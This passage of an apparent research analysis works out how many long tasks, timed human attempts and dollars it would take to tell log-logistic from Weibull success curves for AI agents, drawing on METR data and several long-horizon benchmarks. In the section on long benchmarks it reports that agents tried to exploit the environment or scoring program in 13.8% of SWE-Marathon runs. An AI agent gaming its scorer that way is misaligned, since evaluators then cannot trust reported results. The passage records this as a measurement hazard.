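The anonymous paper also assumes that difficulty doesn't change with task length, and acknowledges that this kind of data can't test the assumption. If difficulty grows with length, the paper's method adds that growth to k. In the earlier example, the hazard was constant during each task but twice as high on tasks four times as long. If that pattern held at every length, the method would give k = 1.5, which would indicate a rising hazard.

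## What data would tell the curves apart, and how could they be gathered?

Tasks several times longer than an agent's 50% horizon h would provide the best evidence, because the log-logistic and Weibull curves diverge there. The calculations below use the matched curves from the earlier tables (β = 0.8 and κ ≈ 0.577).

### How many long tasks an experiment needs

At eight times the horizon, the log-logistic curve predicts a success rate of 15.9% and the Weibull curve predicts 10.0%. Suppose an agent attempts n unrelated tasks of this length once each, and a researcher tests whether the results fit the log-logistic prediction, p₀. By the usual conventions, the test should have a 5% chance of rejecting p₀ if it is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the Weibull prediction, p₁, is right instead. This requires about

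n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

tasks. The two square roots are 0.366 and 0.300, so n is (0.717 + 0.252)²/0.059², or about 270. The agent should pass about 43 of the 270 tasks if the log-logistic curve is right and 27 if the Weibull is. METR's TH1.1 suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

A single success on a task eighty times as long as the horizon would be strong evidence for the log-logistic curve over the Weibull curve. If an agent succeeds at each task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the log-logistic curve is right, p is 2.9% at this length, and 100 tasks give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the Weibull curve is right, that chance is below 2%.

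The table converts these numbers into human time, assuming that one person completes each task once.

| Task length | Predicted success (log-logistic, Weibull) | Tasks needed | Human hours if h = 2 hours | Human hours if h = 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4h | 24.8%, 21.4% | 1,200 | 9,600 | 192,000 |
| 8h | 15.9%, 10.0% | 270 | 4,320 | 86,400 |
| 20h | 8.3%, 2.0% | 110 | 4,400 | 88,000 |
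| 80h | 2.9%, 0.02% | 100 | 16,000 | 320,000 |

METR's original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts. The least time-consuming experiment in the table would take 1.7 times as many hours for an agent with a two-hour horizon and 34 times as many for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, or about 43 years of one person's full-time work.

The number of tasks needed depends only on their length relative to the agent's horizon, so the total human time doubles whenever the horizon does. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, the human time needed to test the newest agent rises tenfold in a year.

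These figures are too low because they treat the agent's horizon as known. Researchers have to estimate it, and a Weibull curve with a slightly longer horizon matches the log-logistic more closely. With the 13% shift described earlier, the Weibull prediction at eight horizons rises to 11.8%, and the experiment needs about 580 tasks. At twenty horizons it needs only about 145, so twenty is the better choice. If the horizon is two hours, those 145 tasks would take humans 40 hours each, or 5,800 hours in total.

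For the strongest agents, the uncertainty in the horizon is far greater than 13%. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Testing the tail therefore also requires good data near the horizon.

### What it would cost

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. At that rate, the 270-task experiment would cost about $216,000 for the two-hour agent and $4.3 million for the 40-hour agent. These estimates cover only the timed attempts, not designing the tasks or checking that they can be scored fairly.

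Failed attempts would raise the two totals to about $1.1 million and $22 million. This assumes five attempts per success, the rate estimated earlier for twelve-hour tasks, and that every attempt runs to full length. These sums are small for a large AI company but large for a non-profit.

Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee expects METR to struggle to find experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. The people who agree might also be unusual, which would make their times a poor guide to how long a typical professional needs.

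The way developers choose tasks can also distort the result. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that AI models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. If developers keep a long task because current agents fail it, the measured success rate on long tasks will be lower than the rate on long tasks in general. An agent whose success rate follows a log-logistic curve could then appear to follow a Weibull curve. To avoid this bias, developers would have to choose the long tasks before seeing how agents do on them.

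### Very short tasks are cheap but fragile

The curves also differ on tasks much shorter than the horizon. At one hundredth of the horizon, the log-logistic curve predicts that 2.5% of runs fail, and the Weibull curve predicts 4.7%. By the same formula, about 440 tasks would be enough to tell them apart. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, each task would take a person 24 minutes. Timing one person on each task would take 176 hours in total, about 1/500 of the time needed at eight horizons.

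But a few faulty tasks would make the two curves impossible to tell apart. If about 2.3% of the tasks, or ten out of 440, were impossible to complete because of a scoring error or missing file, an agent that followed the log-logistic curve would fail as often as the Weibull curve predicts. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that AI companies relied on for years, contain errors.

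Telling smaller failure rates apart takes many more tasks. Hamilton estimated that detecting a difference at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, ideally fairly independent of each other. Hamilton's example gives both curves a 0.01% failure rate, so the intended difference is unclear. By the formula above, telling a 0.1% failure rate from 0.2% takes about 10,000 tasks. The expected difference is then ten failures, which ten broken tasks could also produce.

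METR suggests a more modest target of about 300 tasks in each range of lengths for measuring 99% horizons. Meeting that target wouldn't establish what happens on long tasks, because an agent's careless errors on short tasks may follow a different curve from its failures on month-long projects. For the 40-hour agent, 24-minute tasks also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with length, so both formulas may fail there.

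### Expert estimates instead of timed attempts

Asking an expert to estimate how long a task would take is far cheaper than paying someone to do it, but errors in the estimates can make success rates appear to follow a different curve.

Suppose the Weibull curve is right, but the long tasks take people less time than labelled. The agent will then pass more of them than the Weibull curve predicts for the labelled length. The table shows how far the labelled lengths must exceed the true ones for the agent's success rate to match the log-logistic prediction.

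| Labelled length | Exaggeration that makes a Weibull agent look log-logistic |
| --- | --- |
| 8h | 1.5 times |
| 20h | 2.2 times |
| 80h | 4.8 times |

The comparison at eight horizons is therefore very sensitive to timing errors, and comparisons on longer tasks are less so. By METR's figures, single expert estimates are often wrong by more than a factor of two. The average error over many tasks should be smaller, but nobody knows how large it is for tasks that take several weeks.

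Errors that are as often too high as too low also matter. If the true lengths of tasks labelled 8h were scattered evenly around 8h on a logarithmic scale, with the spread METR found, a Weibull agent would pass about 14% of them instead of 10%. It would gain more successes on the tasks shorter than 8h than it would lose on the longer ones. An analyst who trusted the labels would probably conclude that the log-logistic curve was right.

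It might work well to combine the two methods by estimating the length of every task and then timing people on a random sample. Given METR's figures for the errors in estimates and in single attempts, timing 30 tasks would show how much the estimates exaggerate on average, to within a factor of about 1.6. That is precise enough for tasks twenty times as long as the agent's horizon, but not for tasks eight times as long. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, timing one success on each of 30 forty-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours, compared with 5,800 hours for all 145 tasks.

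### Several attempts per task, including the failures

Timing three people on each task would make the human times more accurate, but more tasks would usually be a better use of the money. METR's figures imply that a single successful attempt is typically off by a factor of about 2.2, and the average of three by about 1.6. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, by a typical factor of 4.7 in Moss's estimate. The two sources of variation together come to a factor of about 5.7 with one attempt per task and 5.0 with three. Tripling the human hours thus removes little of the variation. (Moss's figure may already include some timing error, in which case extra attempts would help somewhat more.)

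Several attempts are more useful for finding errors that all go in one direction. If only the fastest people finish the long tasks, averaging more successful attempts won't correct the time estimates. Survival analysis can correct them by including the failed attempts, which METR has already paid for.

The correction raised horizons in ErnestScribbler's analysis, and it could also change the shape of the curve. It would probably change the times of long tasks most, because people fail those more often. If tasks labelled 8 hours really take about twice that long, an agent that follows the log-logistic curve will pass 10% of them, the same share that the Weibull curve predicts.

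Survival analysis assumes that people who stop would otherwise have taken about as long as similar people who carried on. This may not hold for METR's contractors, who often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Recording why each person stopped would help. METR could also assign people to tasks at random, so that the hardest tasks don't go mainly to the strongest people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

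### Long benchmarks from other groups

METR could take some long tasks from other benchmarks, but many benchmarks described as "long-horizon" don't report how long the tasks take humans. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) notes that some measure length by the number of steps a model takes, and others make tasks long by chaining milestones together. Both kinds of length would have to be converted to human time before they could go on the horizontal axis of a success curve.

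Many benchmarks also publish only an overall score. One number can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so when METR compared horizons across fields, it assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling (β of about 0.87) for these benchmarks. A horizon calculated this way can't be used to test the curve's shape, because the calculation assumes it.

Three recent benchmarks have long tasks with estimated human times. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains large software projects, such as building a C compiler or porting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, to another programming language. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, agents must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The third is GeneBench-Pro, a set of genomics and biomedical problems described in *BixBench3* (2026).

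| Benchmark | Size | Estimated human time per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 tasks | 40 to 400 hours |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | up to months |
| GeneBench-Pro | 129 problems | 10 to 40 hours |

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each SWE-Marathon task, and each combination passed fewer than 30% of its runs. If the typical task takes 126 hours, the logarithmic midpoint of the range, a 30% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about 44 hours on the log-logistic curve and 48 hours on the Weibull. The result is compatible with either curve because the typical task is only about three horizons long for such an agent. These tasks would be more useful for telling the curves apart with an agent whose horizon is six hours, for which the typical task is about twenty horizons long.

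Twenty tasks are also too few. Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars as though a system's 100 runs were independent, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points at a 30% success rate. If runs on the same task are as strongly correlated as METR's seem to be, the standard error is over 8 points.

Cheating is another problem on very long tasks. Desai and colleagues found that agents tried to exploit the environment or the scoring program in 13.8% of runs. They had used a "cheating" agent to search each task for loopholes before accepting it, and they audited the runs afterwards. Testing the tail requires such checks because the Weibull curve predicts almost no successes at eighty horizons. If the scoring program wrongly passed 3% of attempts there, the results would look log-logistic.

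SWE-Marathon also stops agents after two to ten hours, depending on the task. If agents run out of time more often on the longest projects, success rates will decline faster with project length than they would without a limit.

In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the log-logistic curve gives a 36% chance of success on a two-week task and 9% on a 17-week task. The time estimate is far too wide for this single task to be informative about the curve.

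The Decoder reports that the top score is 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The current leaderboard has 30 tasks, made up of 15 programs in two programming languages each. An agent that can rebuild a program in one language can probably often do so in the other, so these tasks provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would. The agents may also have seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI found that they rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had memorised, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped.

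**GeneBench-Pro** is the only one of the three with nearly enough problems for the calculations above. If an agent had a one-hour horizon on these problems, a typical 20-hour problem would be twenty horizons long, and the 129 problems would be close to the 145 needed. Researchers would also need many shorter problems of the same kind to establish the horizon, and measured times for at least a sample of the long ones. The result would apply to only one field, which might not resemble software.

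Tasks can also be so hard that every agent fails. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects involving many online services, and none completed a whole project. Zero successes in 32 attempts are compatible with any true success rate up to about 9%, which includes both curves' predictions at eighty horizons. The best agent fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks, but subtask results can't replace results on whole projects, because agents did substantially worse on the same subtasks within a complete project than in isolation.

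### Records of real work

Companies already pay people for long projects, so existing records might replace some timed attempts. But the price of a freelance job is a poor substitute for its length in a success curve, at least until someone explains why OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. METR notes this result but doesn't know the reason for it.

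Screen recordings or logs from coding tools would measure working time more directly. METR has suggested using them for a different purpose, to work out how much agents speed up research. Researchers could get hundreds of long tasks from these records without hiring people to repeat the work.

The people in such records would usually know the project already, though, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. If the short tasks were timed with newcomers and the long ones with insiders, the long tasks would look much too short and success would seem to decline too fast. Many employees also use AI now, which shortens the recorded times. Someone would have to write a specification and an automatic test for each project, or judge the results by hand.

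### New task families or more runs

Eight runs on each of 34 long tasks would give 272 results, but only about as much information as 54 independent runs, given the correlation of 0.58 estimated earlier for runs on the same task. Results on tasks from the same family are also correlated, so an experiment with 270 independent tasks of one length would need more than three times as many families as the whole of TH1.1.

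A second run can still be worth paying for when tasks are expensive. It adds about 27% to the information from a task, and 27% of the minimum cost of one human attempt at a 320-hour task is about $4,250. The most expensive MirrorCode run that Epoch AI mentions cost $2,600, so even at that price a second run would be better value than adding more timed tasks. A third run adds only another 12%, worth about $2,000, so it would be worth buying for tasks that are cheap to run but not for the most expensive ones. Repeated runs also help estimate how much tasks differ in risk.

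### Better curves for the same data

Giving all agents the same slope requires no new data and has improved predictions in two separate analyses. The slope is then estimated from every agent's results, so it depends less on one agent's luck. However, this doesn't add any long tasks. If the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 happen to be unusually easy for their length, twenty agents will all do better on them than they would on typical tasks of that length. A shared slope could also hide a real difference in how the strongest agents fail.

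Researchers could avoid choosing a formula by fitting a flexible curve that never rises as tasks get longer. This could reveal a flat or steep stretch that both formulas would miss, but it requires data at every length where the curve can bend. Measuring a success rate of about 16% to within 5 percentage points takes some 200 tasks of the same length, so measuring success rates at three lengths among the longest tasks would take hundreds of tasks.

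Even a flexible curve needs an assumption about tasks longer than any in the data. Nguyen and Fithian use a natural cubic spline, which continues as a straight line outside the range of the data. In their model, a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time gives the log-logistic formula. Their curve would therefore have a log-logistic tail on month-long tasks, regardless of how agents actually perform on them.

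### Testing weaker agents

Researchers can study the tail of the curve without waiting for longer tasks, because tasks near the best agents' horizons are far beyond those of older agents. If an agent has a one-hour horizon, a task of eight hours or more is at least eight times that horizon. TH1.1 already has 31 tasks that long, with results for many agents.

There are too few existing tasks to tell which curve is right. If all 31 were exactly eight hours long, the log-logistic curve would predict about five successes and the Weibull about three. For an agent with a six-minute horizon, the same tasks are at least eighty horizons long. Even if the log-logistic curve were right, that agent would have at most a 60% chance of passing at least one of them. Testing several weak agents adds less evidence than it seems to, since they are likely to succeed on the same few easy tasks.

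A success on a task this long could also come from a mistaken label or a scoring loophole. Researchers would need to inspect each one by hand, which is feasible because there would be so few.

Old agents are also becoming harder to test. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 earlier models when it introduced TH1.1. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets them use tools. If long tasks are built in 2027, it may be too late to test many of the agents that could have been most informative.

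The tail of a weak agent's curve may have a different shape from a strong agent's. An older agent might fail a 40-hour task because it loses track of earlier work, while a newer one might fail because it misjudges what the user wants. Agents with horizons of a few minutes are also harder to compare with current agents because the flat stretch of their curves, between 2 and 30 minutes, lies close to the horizon or just beyond it. An agent with a horizon of about two hours avoids this second problem.

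GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would be a reasonable older agent to test if it remains available. On 145 unrelated 40-hour tasks, an agent with a two-hour horizon should pass about 12 if the log-logistic curve is right and about 4 if the shifted Weibull curve is. The same tasks would be close to the horizon of an agent such as GPT-6 Astra, and could be used to measure its success rate there with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Some of the tasks could come from the TH2 suite used by Kinniment and colleagues, which includes longer tasks than TH1.1. Running the older agent on this set would cost far less than building tasks 20 times as long as the newest agent's horizon, which would each take a person about 800 hours to complete.
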